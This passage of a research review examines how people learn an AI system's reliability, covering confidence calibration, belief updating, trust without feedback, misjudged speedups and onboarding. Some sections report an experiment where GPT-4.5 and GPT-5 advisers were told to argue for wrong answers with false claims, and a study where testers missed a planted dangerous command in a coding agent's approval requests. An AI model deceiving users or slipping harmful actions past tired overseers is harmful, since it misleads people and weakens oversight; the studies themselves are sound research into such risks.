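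The diagrams may also have been too similar in difficulty. The simplest had three boxes, and the most complex had seven and an extra connection. A complex diagram takes longer to draw, but most adults could draw either. By contrast, about 9% of people failed the easy maths problems and 77% failed the hard ones.

*How Accurate Does It Feel?* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2023) found that the difficulty of the sentences a program got wrong clearly affected how accurate people thought it was. The 225 participants judged programs that sorted sentences by whether the writer wanted a laptop or a jacket. Three of the programs were equally accurate, at 73%, but made mistakes on different sentences. Participants thought a program was less accurate when it failed on easy sentences, such as one asking for pockets and a hood, than when it failed on sentences that could have been about either product.

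That effect doesn't require projection, because people may not notice a mistake when they are unsure of the answer. They may also think right answers are wrong. Participants rated a perfect program as less accurate when some sentences were ambiguous. Anthis and colleagues' participants saw a summary with the percentage of errors, so they had little chance to overlook any. But Dreyfuss and Raux also told participants whether each answer was right, so unnoticed mistakes can't explain their maths results.

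In their explanation, Anthis and colleagues distinguish alignment, which is how well an AI's pattern of success matches what a user expected, from clarity, which is how certain the user is about that pattern. When an AI makes errors on simple diagrams, alignment is poor but clarity is high. On this account, alignment would matter mainly because it lets users reach clarity from fewer examples.

The experiment didn't vary clarity, so it can't confirm this. Bids for individual diagrams would help, because the average bid could be the same whether people had learned the pattern or were still projecting. After seeing the tool fail on simple diagrams, people who had learned the pattern should bid more for complex diagrams than simple ones, while people still projecting should bid more for simple diagrams whichever errors they had seen.

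A further analysis suggests that familiarity with AI matters. Among participants who had seen five errors, those who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less if the errors were on simple diagrams. Participants who followed AI more closely showed no such difference, perhaps because they already knew that these systems can fail at simple things. Anthis and colleagues had not planned this comparison and made dozens of others, but the result remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

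They propose a follow-up in which errors would either depend on something hard to notice, such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels, or follow no pattern. They expect that hiding the pattern would put people off more than making it counterintuitive.

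## How feedback changes a user's beliefs

A wrong first impression of an AI system does little harm if the user corrects it after seeing a few results. Error-driven learning is one account of how people do this. A person expects a result, sees what happens, and shifts the expectation in proportion to the error. Psychologists developed the idea to explain how animals learn that a signal predicts food, and researchers now apply it to people learning about an AI.

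### Learning what a confidence score means

Some AI systems show their confidence in each answer, but it is often too high or too low. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn to correct for this. They recruited 200 people online, who each completed 50 rounds. In each round, participants watched moving dots for one second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the answer was right, immediately learned whether their judgement was correct, and earned a cent if it was.

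The two colours always had the same number of dots, so looking harder didn't help. The simulated AI was also right exactly half the time on average, so accepting all its answers scored no better than rejecting them all. Participants could beat chance only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy. Li and Steyvers gave each participant one of four versions.

| Version of the AI | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Correct judgements, rounds 1–10 | Correct judgements, rounds 41–50 |
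|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Participants with the overconfident AI learned to be suspicious mainly of its wrong answers. In the last ten rounds, they accepted 92% of its right answers and only 19% of its wrong ones, down from 62% of wrong answers in the first ten.

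Participants with the reversed AI began below chance because they trusted its most confident answers, which were usually wrong. Their accuracy later averaged 69%, but 44% of them were non-learners, whom Li and Steyvers defined as people who judged no more than 60% of the last 20 answers correctly. Less than 15% were non-learners with the other versions. The cutoff is rough, since someone who guessed throughout would still be counted as a learner about 13% of the time.

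In all four versions, the task was easier than it is with most real systems, because the AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. A person who knew this pattern could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. If a model is equally confident whether it is right or wrong, users can't learn anything about its confidence score from feedback.

### One step of error-driven learning

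To explain the results, Li and Steyvers describe each participant's beliefs with two numbers. Baseline trust, *b*, is how far the participant trusts the AI regardless of its stated confidence. Sensitivity, *w*, is how much the stated confidence affects that trust. Together they give the perceived accuracy *v*, the chance the participant gives an answer of being right when the AI's confidence is *c*:

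log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

The quantity log(*c* / (1 − *c*)) is the log odds of *c*. It is 0 at 50%, about 1.39 at 80% and −1.39 at 20%. Someone with a baseline of 0 and a sensitivity of 1 treats the AI's confidence as the probability that it is right. Someone with a negative sensitivity thinks the more confident the AI is, the less likely it is to be right.

After each round the participant compares the result *g*, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, with the perceived accuracy. Both numbers then change in proportion to the difference:

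new *b* = *b* + *α* × (*g* − *v*)

new *w* = *w* + *α* × (*g* − *v*) × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

Here *α* is the learning rate. The full model has separate rates for *b* and *w*, and for right and wrong answers, but a single rate of 0.18 is enough to show how it works.

Li and Steyvers estimate that participants started with an average baseline of 0.60 and sensitivity of 0.69. For an answer given at 80% confidence, the log odds of being right are 0.60 + 0.69 × 1.39, or about 1.56, which is a perceived accuracy of 83%. If the answer turns out to be wrong, the difference is 0 − 0.83 = −0.83, so the baseline falls by 0.18 × 0.83, to 0.45, and the sensitivity falls by 0.18 × 0.83 × 1.39, to 0.48. The AI's next answer at 80% confidence then has a perceived accuracy of about 75%.

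| AI's stated confidence | Perceived accuracy at the start | After a wrong answer at 80% | After a right answer at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 83% | 75% | 84% |
| 50% | 65% | 61% | 65% |
| 20% | 41% | 45% | 40% |

The wrong answer changes beliefs far more than the right one because it is more surprising. It also changes beliefs about confidence levels the participant hasn't seen yet, and makes an answer given at 20% look slightly more reliable. This helps people learn a pattern from few rounds if the formula can describe that pattern. It couldn't describe an AI that was unreliable only at medium confidence, because perceived accuracy in the formula can only rise or fall steadily with confidence.

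With the reversed AI, wrong answers at 80% confidence and right answers at 20% confidence were both common. If the two alternated, a participant with these starting values and a learning rate of 0.18 would have a negative sensitivity after five rounds. Participants who learned the pattern ended with an average sensitivity of −2.15. Non-learners ended at 0.01, so they had apparently stopped taking high confidence as a good sign but had not started taking it as a bad one. Li and Steyvers attribute this to slower learning about sensitivity. After wrong answers, the learning rate was 0.015 for non-learners and 0.50 for learners. But they estimated these rates from the same judgements they used to label people as learners, so the rates describe the difference between the groups more than they explain it.

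With the overconfident AI, average baseline trust fell to −1.9 and sensitivity rose to about 2.8. At the start of the experiment, a typical participant would have leaned towards accepting any answer given at 30% confidence or more. With the later values, this cutoff rose to about 66%, most of the way to the best cutoff of 75%.

Li and Steyvers also conclude that people learn most from the most informative errors. Baseline trust in the overconfident AI changed faster after wrong answers (a rate of 0.46) than after right ones (0.29), and they attribute this difference to mistakes made with high confidence. However, their settings imply that fewer than 2% of this AI's wrong answers appeared with a confidence of 80% or more, so most participants can't have seen many confident mistakes.

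### How far a belief should move

Error-driven learning describes how beliefs change, but not how much they should change. For the latter, researchers use Bayes' rule, which gives the probability a rational person should assign to a claim after seeing new evidence. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju compare people's beliefs with this benchmark in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*.

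The 240 participants used a simulated assistant to check grammar, plan a day's travel and answer questions about pictures. It was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. The researchers chose these figures for the experiment, so the figures don't show what current AI can do. Each task lasted ten rounds, and the order varied between participants. In each round, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

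The benchmark treats a person's starting belief as if it came from results seen earlier. If someone starts by giving the AI a chance *p* of being right, and holds that belief as firmly as if it came from *S* results, then after *c* right answers and *f* wrong ones the belief should be

(*S* × *p* + *c*) / (*S* + *c* + *f*)

Suppose *p* is 70% and *S* is 10, as if the person had already seen seven right answers and three wrong ones. One more wrong answer should lower the belief to 7/11, or 64%, while one more right answer should raise it to 8/11, or 73%. As results accumulate, each new one counts for less, and their order doesn't affect the final belief.

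To find *S*, the researchers asked participants before each task what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong answer. Someone who starts at 70% and replies "73%" and "64%" has an *S* of 10. A wider gap between the two replies means a weaker starting belief.

Participants' beliefs moved in the right direction, but on average only 0.52 times as far as the benchmark. In the example, one wrong answer would lower the belief to about 67% instead of 64%. Fewer than half of the rounds came from participants whose replies passed the strictest consistency checks, but looser checks gave similar ratios of 0.47 to 0.49.

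*S* comes from participants' own replies, so people changed their beliefs about half as much as they had predicted they would. They may have been too slow to learn, or have exaggerated beforehand how much a single result would sway them. Someone who held the 70% belief as firmly as if it came from 21 results should move to 67% after one wrong answer.

Users' beliefs affected how much they relied on the AI. According to the researchers' statistical model, a user who lets the AI answer half the time would let it answer about 64% of the time if their estimate of its accuracy rose by 30 percentage points. If their confidence in themselves rose by 30 points instead, they would let it answer about 39% of the time.

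### Beliefs that carry over to the next task

Participants partly carried their rating of the AI from one task into the next. For every 10 points higher that someone rated the AI at the end of one task, they rated it about 3 points higher at the start of the next, or 4 points in a simpler analysis. Suppose two people are about to use the same assistant to plan travel. One has just finished the picture questions and rates the AI at 80%, and the other has just finished grammar and rates it at 40%. On average, the first would start the travel task rating it 12 to 17 points higher than the second.

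Some of this could come from people who are generally optimistic about AI. People who trusted automation more in general had higher starting beliefs, by about 8 points for each point on a five-point scale. But the AI's actual accuracy in the previous task also predicted the next starting belief, as long as the analysis left out what participants had come to believe about it. Optimism can't explain that because the order of tasks was random, so experience with one task must have affected expectations of the next.

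Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational standard, which seems too strict. All three tasks involved the same assistant, and someone who knows nothing about how well it plans travel might reasonably treat its performance on grammar as weak evidence. How much to carry over depends on how strongly the system's abilities are correlated, which a new user can't know. Carrying beliefs over does the most harm when someone moves from a task the system does well to one it does badly. If beliefs also change slowly, the user may accept many wrong answers before lowering their expectations.

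### When reported beliefs stay the same

Participants usually kept the same estimate rather than moving halfway, even though the average rate was about one half. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed all 7,200 rounds and found that the estimate stayed the same in 67.3% of them. In 76.4% of rounds, it changed by less than 5 points or not at all. When estimates did change, they moved by about 0.95 times the benchmark on average, compared with 0.49 across all estimates.

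The researchers warn against concluding from this that people ignored most results and learned almost perfectly from the rest, because what people report is not quite what they believe. Suppose someone's belief starts at 70% and falls by 3 points after each of three wrong answers, to 67%, 64% and 61%. Rounded to the nearest ten, their reports will be 70%, 60% and 60%. Only the second report changes, by 10 points, although the person learned the same amount each time. Looking only at the reports that changed therefore makes the learning seem much stronger than it was.

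Rounding is probably only part of the explanation. In the example, the reports fall by 10 points in total and the belief by 9, so rounding hides the individual steps but hardly affects the overall change. For the average to be half the benchmark, people must also have left some changes unreported or changed their minds less than the benchmark requires.

People may change their beliefs without reporting it, because a little extra effort can make them report changes much less often. Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg (2024), in *Further perceptions of probability*, had 60 people watch 2,000 draws from a box of red and blue rings and use a slider to estimate the share of blue rings after each draw. For half of them, the slider followed the mouse, while the others had to drag it. Those who had to drag it changed their estimates about once every 25 draws, compared with once every 6 for the rest.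 Yet their estimates were no less accurate overall, which suggests that they kept learning between reports.

Part of that gap comes from a few people who almost never moved the slider, in a group that didn't know the contents of the box could change. Among people who knew, the averages were about 10 draws with dragging and 5 without, which is still a large difference for such a small inconvenience.

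People who keep reporting the same belief aren't always indifferent. *Belief Adjustment*, an economics experiment, found that people kept the same estimate for stretches even though their pay depended on what they reported.

Some of the assistant's users never changed their estimate in all 30 rounds, even though their estimates were about 30 points off at the start and the end. Other users' estimates improved from about 31 points off to 21. The choices of those who never changed their estimate might show whether they had learned anything. If their beliefs were really fixed, they should have kept using the AI as often after a run of errors as before. Biswas and colleagues leave a joint analysis of beliefs and choices to future work.

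### Why learning looks fast in one experiment and slow in another

Participants seemed to learn faster in the dot experiment than in the three-task experiment, and much of the difference is due to the number of rounds. Participants in the three-task experiment had ten rounds before the task changed. In the first ten rounds of Li and Steyvers' dot experiment, participants judged between 42% and 62% of answers correctly, depending on the version, which is not far from guessing. If the dot experiment had stopped there, its participants would also have seemed to learn slowly.

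The two experiments also measured different things, one yes-or-no judgements and the other ratings on a slider. At the start, a typical participant thought that an answer given at 50% confidence had a 65% chance of being right. With the overconfident AI, such answers were nearly always wrong. Once the participant's estimate fell below 50%, they would begin to reject these answers, and a large share of yes-or-no judgements would go from wrong to right. On a slider, the same change might be only 16 points, from 65% to 49%. Scores based on yes-or-no judgements can therefore rise quickly while beliefs change moderately.

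A single result was also much more informative in the dot experiment than in the three-task experiment. About 2% of the standard AI's right answers came with a confidence below 50%, compared with about 98% of the reversed AI's. After one such answer, a user who had considered both possibilities could have been almost sure which AI they had. In the three-task experiment, ten results from an assistant that is right 60% of the time leave a margin of error of about 30 percentage points, so even a perfect learner would be unsure of its accuracy.

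So participants with the reversed AI learned slowly, given the evidence they had. This agrees with *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021), which found, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets, that people react too little to strong evidence and too much to weak evidence. The three-task experiment fits less well, because its individual results were weak evidence, yet reported beliefs moved too little. The many unchanged reports may be part of the reason.

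People may also learn at two speeds at once. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, compared several models of learning using data from 240 students who classified ships with help from an automated adviser. After each ship, the students saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the adviser would be right next time. In most versions its reliability changed partway through without warning. The model that fitted best overall keeps two running estimates, each of which follows the rule

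new estimate = old estimate + *α* × (result − old estimate)

One estimate has a low learning rate and the other a high one. People normally report the estimate with the low rate, but switch to the other when the two are far enough apart.

In one version of the experiment, the average rates were close to 0.03 and 0.35, and the average threshold was close to 30 points. A person with these values might start with both estimates at 80%. After one wrong answer, the slow estimate is 78% and the fast one is 52%. The 26-point gap is below the threshold, so the person reports the slow estimate, 78%. After a second wrong answer, the estimates are 75% and 34%. The gap now exceeds the threshold, so the person reports the fast estimate, 34%. If the next answer is right, the estimates become 76% and 57%, and the person goes back to reporting the slow one, 76%. This person would seem to overreact to errors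 if asked about the adviser after the second answer, but would seem hardly affected by them if asked after the first or third.

This model was the best in seven of the eight versions, while a Bayesian model that gives old and new results equal weight was the best for at most 9% of the students with a clear result. The design partly explains this, since recent results deserve more weight when reliability can change. The experiments also provide evidence on the puzzle of the unchanged reports, because the slider went back to 50% before every estimate, so leaving it alone did not repeat the previous answer. Even so, a model with no learning was the best for between 7% and 47% of the students with a clear result, depending on the version. Some people's beliefs do seem to stay the same, although Strickland and colleagues suggest that these students may not have been trying to learn.

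Both the ship experiments and the three-task experiment are about a system's overall success rate, not its error boundary. The adviser's errors were unrelated to the ships' features, so its users had no pattern to find. Li and Steyvers' participants did learn which answers to doubt, but a single number on the screen was almost enough to identify them. Players of the assembly-line game had to find the pattern in the objects themselves, and one player needed about 45 rounds to do it. In all these experiments, people saw the right answer every time. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) finds that such feedback is crucial for learning how reliable an AI's advice is.

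## What users learn when no one shows them the right answer

Outside the laboratory, someone who asks a chatbot about a rash or a tenancy agreement usually sees only its answer, so a mistake they don't notice looks the same as a right answer. Suppose an AI gets 20 of 100 questions wrong and the user catches 5 of the mistakes. If the user counts everything else as correct, the AI will seem 95% accurate.

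### Five conversations with an adviser

Jones, Wong and colleagues tested whether people can learn how reliable an AI is without this feedback. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* reports four experiments, three with American undergraduates and one with adults recruited online. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually for about a minute each, and answered those again. The AI adviser was GPT-4.5, or GPT-5 in the last experiment. The researchers told the AI which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims.

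In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often participants then switched to its answer.

| Experiment | Adviser | Participants saw the correct answers | Adviser right every time before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
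| 2 | AI | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | AI | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | AI | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | AI | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | Person | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

When participants saw the correct answers, they followed an AI with a good record more often than one with a bad record. Without feedback, the record made no detectable difference. The third experiment's 10-point gap in favour of the unhelpful AI could easily be due to chance.

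The first two experiments ended with a question the participant was unsure about. The third ended with the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so on that question the AI always argued for a wrong answer. Two-thirds of the participants who had seen the AI be right four times out of four gave up their correct answer. Feedback had taught them that the AI was generally reliable but not when it was likely to be wrong, which made them easier to mislead when it was.

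Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in AI advisers and lose it rather than gain more. In the first conversations of the fourth experiment, participants who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 83% of the time. In the first experiment, the share who switched to the never-right AI's answer fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth. The second experiment gave no feedback and found no systematic change. But the third experiment suggests that people can gain trust too. Participants who saw the correct answers followed the always-right AI 67% of the time, compared with 38% for those who didn't. Perhaps trust has more room to grow when people are sure of their own answers.

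### Noticing errors without distrusting the adviser

Participants without feedback noticed some errors. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, those who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. The difference disappeared for participants who saw the AI's answer without a conversation, so discussion may help people spot a bad argument.

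Even so, participants who had resisted several false claims were no warier in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that these participants were confident enough to keep their own answers but not confident enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

In the second experiment, participants followed the always-right AI and the never-right AI equally often. But when they rated how often the AI had said something wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7, the always-right one averaged 3.0 and the never-right one 4.0. These ratings don't necessarily show that people recognised the AI as unreliable while they were using it. Some may have decided afterwards that its advice was poor because they remembered rejecting it often.

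Earlier studies found that people can sometimes judge an adviser without feedback, partly by how often it agrees with them. If every question has two possible answers, and the user and the adviser make errors independently,

agreement = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *a*)

where *q* is the user's accuracy and *a* is the adviser's. A user who is right 80% of the time will agree with a perfect adviser on 80% of questions and with one that is always wrong on 20%. But a user who is right half the time will agree with both on 50%, and so learn nothing about either.

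Jones and colleagues deliberately put their participants in the second position. Across the first four conversations, each participant started with two right answers and two wrong ones, and the AI agreed with exactly two of the four. This probably makes the experiments harder than much everyday use, because people sometimes ask an AI about things they know. But people often ask because they don't know the answer, and then the AI's agreement tells them little. Agreement can also mislead people when they share the AI's mistakes, as they did in 10 of every 23 AI errors in the data that Berger and colleagues combined.

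### Human advisers and what protected participants

In the fourth experiment, some participants acted as advisers and argued for answers the researchers assigned them. Across all five conversations, people ended up choosing the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. A perfect record helped the AI considerably, but the 6-point difference it made for human advisers could be due to chance.

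This doesn't show that people ignore a colleague's track record, because the human advisers may have explained their right answers too poorly to get credit for them. They often had to defend answers they didn't understand, and even when arguing for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI.

Participants who had the correct answer were less likely to switch to the AI's wrong one when they were more confident. In a statistical model of all four experiments, those who were 50% confident switched about 82% of the time, compared with 60% for those who were 90% confident. But confidence was a poor guide to who was right, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

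People who enjoy thinking hard were also somewhat harder to persuade. People who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability gave more correct answers at the start, but were no better at resisting the AI.

Jones and colleagues didn't pay participants for accuracy, and people might be more careful when a mistake has consequences for them. The AI's messages were also meant to persuade them, whereas an ordinary chatbot's errors are usually unintentional. Five short conversations can't show what people learn over months.

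Studies of longer use show that users' trust can grow, but not that users learn which answers to doubt. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people three times and found that confidence in AI-assisted solutions to one complex problem rose from 63.6% to 93.8%. Participants' ability to solve problems alone did not improve to match. The higher confidence may have been partly justified if the AI tools they used improved between surveys. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a field study in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI even though they recognised its imperfections.

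### Misjudging the time AI saves

People can time themselves when they work with AI, but they can't see how long the same task would have taken without it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) compared working times with and without AI, using 16 software developers and 246 tasks. The developers worked on projects they had contributed to for five years on average, and for nearly every task a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. They mainly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since surpassed.

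Before the tasks, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but tasks had taken 19% longer with AI. The developers also showed no clear sign of getting faster over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor.

These developers had some skill at judging time. Their forecasts of how long tasks would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. They were also selective, keeping fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and other developers usually reviewed the finished code. So they had good evidence about the quality of the AI's code but little about how much time it saved them, and they misjudged the time.

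The size of the slowdown is less certain than the headline figure suggests. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalyses the data and finds support for both "19% slower" and "24% more hours", depending on the kind of average. One of its margins of error runs from 0.2% less time to 41.6% more, so it just includes no effect. But the 20% saving that the developers believed they had made is well outside that range. METR (2025), the research organisation that ran the trial, considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a more robust conclusion than the slowdown.

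Newer tools probably do save developers time. In a follow-up that METR (2026) began in August 2025, ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. Both margins of error include zero, but METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks from the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. Developers who avoid working without AI also miss the chance to compare how long their work takes with and without it.

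METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI had changed their work. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group for how much AI increased the value of their work. METR suspects this is because its staff knew about the earlier misjudgement and corrected for it, although they may also do different kinds of work.

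Such misjudgements may arise partly because people mistake ease for speed. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used 24 short tasks, such as naming Olympic medallists and summarising an article. One group of 401 people predicted how long the tasks would take, and another 836 people did them, alone or with GPT-4o. Predictions for working alone were within about 3 seconds on average, but the tasks took almost a minute longer than predicted with AI.

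People expected the AI to save them 68 seconds on a task, and expected help from a highly intelligent person to save 17. The AI actually saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks and made no measurable difference on the easy ones. A faster model would hardly have helped, because GPT-4o took only about 3 seconds to respond and most of the time went on writing prompts and reading answers. But people who used the AI rated the work 0.6 points less effortful on a seven-point scale.

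Yu and colleagues found that how often people used AI did not predict how far they misjudged the time it saved. Each use may show people that AI makes a task easier, but not how long the task would have taken without it. However, the researchers compared the averages of two groups, so they could not test whether individuals' predictions improved with practice. All the tasks also took less than five minutes, and AI may save more time on longer ones.

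### Understanding how an assistant works

People who write in a language they know well can often see an AI's mistakes for themselves. In *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026), 48 people wrote a cover letter with an assistant based on GPT-3.5. The researchers put a spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five suggestions.

Half the participants watched a four-minute video about how to use the assistant. The others watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it produced its suggestions, but not when they were likely to be wrong. The second group understood the assistant better and found it easier to use, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the system may have made them trust it too much.

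A simpler explanation is that only 42% of the second group were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the first. In a pilot with eight people, those who saw the longer explanation accepted a smaller share of the suggestions that contained errors (11% against 22%). So the experiment is only weak evidence that explanations do harm, but it isn't evidence that understanding how a system works helps people catch its mistakes.

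### Approving and interrupting a coding agent

Users of agents that carry out many steps by themselves must also decide how closely to watch them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. When Anthropic collected the data, in late 2025 and early 2026, the agent asked for permission before each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those with 750. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

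Anthropic thinks experienced users stop checking every step and instead watch for problems. These users interrupt the agent more often, which suggests they aren't just growing careless. But users who have turned approvals off can no longer stop the agent by refusing an action, so they have to interrupt it. Interruptions could therefore rise even if users had learned nothing about the agent's errors.

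Users interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Anthropic doesn't report what share of the agent's errors users stop, or how often they interrupt sound work, so its figures don't measure how well users tell the two apart. People who find the agent useful are also more likely to reach 750 sessions, so some of the difference between new and experienced users may have existed from the start.

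Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides clearer evidence of habit. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans but approve 97% of its requests to take single actions. Most of those actions are harmless, so a high approval rate could be reasonable. But in a study that replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, paid testers caught it about 17% of the time early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published these results to support its decision to replace manual approval with an automatic check as the default on several of its plans from August 2026.

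Error-driven learning would also predict the decline. After dozens of safe requests, people learn to expect requests to be safe. That expectation is nearly always correct, but it fails in the rare case that approval is meant to catch.

### What can stand in for an answer key

Users whose training doesn't include deliberate feedback need other ways to tell whether an AI is right, such as knowing the subject. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, for which Claude rated the user's expertise in the task. Novices' sessions ended in success backed by evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Among sessions that ran into trouble, the figures were 4% for novices and 15% for experts.

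The link is partly circular, because Claude judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected it. Expertise helped here but gave no protection in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. One difference is that their participants rated their own knowledge of a whole field, while Claude rated what users seemed to know about the task in front of them. An accountant who can't program may know which rules a script has to follow, and so notice when it breaks one.

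Tests don't depend on the user's opinion, and they can expose an error within seconds. Programmers often have them, but someone asking for dietary advice doesn't. A test also covers only what its writer thought to check. Users can find out how much time AI saves by occasionally doing a task without it and comparing the times, ideally choosing the task at random, as in METR's trials.

Users often learn little about an AI system's limits from the later consequences of using it. Financial or career advice may take months to prove wrong, and a job application can fail for reasons unrelated to the AI that helped write it. Questions about history or personal relationships may never get a definite answer.

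Even when feedback is available, people have to use it. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* also describes a study that followed chess players who could get feedback on their play from an AI. Whether they improved or stagnated depended on how they chose to engage with it.

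## Teaching users where an AI fails before they use it

People who rarely see the right answer while using an AI can still learn where it fails before they start. A hospital or company can use past cases with known answers to show new users where the AI went wrong and let them practise. Researchers call this onboarding. It resembles the joint training that helped teams learn electronics assembly, except that only the person learns.

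The EU's AI Act has a similar requirement for high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants. Under Article 14, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The article doesn't specify how to teach this or how to test whether an overseer has learned it.

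Under the Act's original timetable, Article 14 was to apply to systems like these from 2 August 2026, and to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest.

### Telling users how accurate the AI is

The simplest thing to teach new users is how often the AI is right. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, used an email assistant that highlighted sentences asking for a meeting. People in a pretest expected about 75% accuracy, so the researchers set the assistant's accuracy to 50% to disappoint most users. They then tried three ways of preparing them: a display of the accuracy to expect, examples of how the assistant recognised requests, and a slider that controlled how readily it highlighted a sentence.

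They also built two versions with the same accuracy. One rarely highlighted a sentence by mistake but missed many requests, while the other did the reverse. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, participants thought the version with few false alarms was less accurate and were less willing to accept it. This may be because ignoring a wrong highlight is easier than noticing a missed request and scheduling the meeting by hand. Preparing users made them significantly more willing to accept the version with few false alarms.

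People can't tell from an average such as 50% which emails to read carefully. Users of the less popular version would have gained more from learning that they could usually trust a highlight, but that its absence meant little.

### Learning from chosen examples

In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) used examples to teach people when to defer to an AI. They cite an earlier finding that an AI's stated accuracy affects people's trust at first, but the effect fades quickly once they see the AI at work.

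The method assumes that people who face a new case think of similar ones. If they have had a lesson on a similar case, they apply it. If not, they fall back on their habits. Each lesson therefore has an example and a radius, which sets how similar a new case must be to the example for the lesson to apply.

A program chooses the lessons one at a time. At each step, it tries each example with different radiuses, calculates how many mistakes the person and the AI would make together if the person learned that lesson, and adds the lesson that prevents the most mistakes. In the version used to teach people, every case within the radius had to call for the same choice, either relying on the AI or not.

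In each lesson, the learner first answers a question or lets the AI answer it. The learner then sees the correct answer, the AI's answer and which choice would have been better. Next, the learner sees two examples from near the edge of the region, which call for opposite choices, and a list of words typical of the region. Finally, the learner writes down a rule.

Mozannar and colleagues tested this on 150 online workers, who answered questions about Wikipedia passages and could use answers from a simulated AI. The AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. One group of 50 had nine of these lessons. Another 50 had examples chosen by an older method, LIME, without the pairs from the edge of the region. The remaining 50 had no lessons but, unlike the other groups, could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

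Half of the first group (25 of 50) wrote accurate rules, compared with 14 of 50 in the LIME group. Others wrote rules that were too broad, such as that the AI was good at questions about people when it was actually good at questions about musicians. On a 0-to-100 scale of how well final answers matched the correct ones, the first group scored 58, the same as the group without lessons. Within the first group, those with accurate rules scored 63 and the rest scored 54. The lessons may not explain that whole gap, because careful people may both write better rules and answer more questions correctly.

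Even people with accurate rules were poor at choosing when to let the AI answer. The AI was right on 7 of the 15 test questions, so it would get an average of 47% right if people chose its questions at random. People with accurate rules scored 53% on the questions they gave to the AI, which is within the margin of error of 47%. The lessons did help people choose which questions to answer themselves. Their own answers scored 68%, compared with 58% in the group without lessons.

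Lessons may also fail to transfer to new tasks. In this experiment, two of the 11 topics had no lesson. When people in the first group let the AI answer, they scored 51 on the topics they had studied and 43 on the other two, but so few questions came from those two topics that the gap could easily be due to chance. People also had no way to apply the lessons to new topics, because the researchers had chosen at random which topics the AI would fail on. Knowing that it was bad at football questions could not help people predict how it would do on films.

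### Finding the regions where an AI fails

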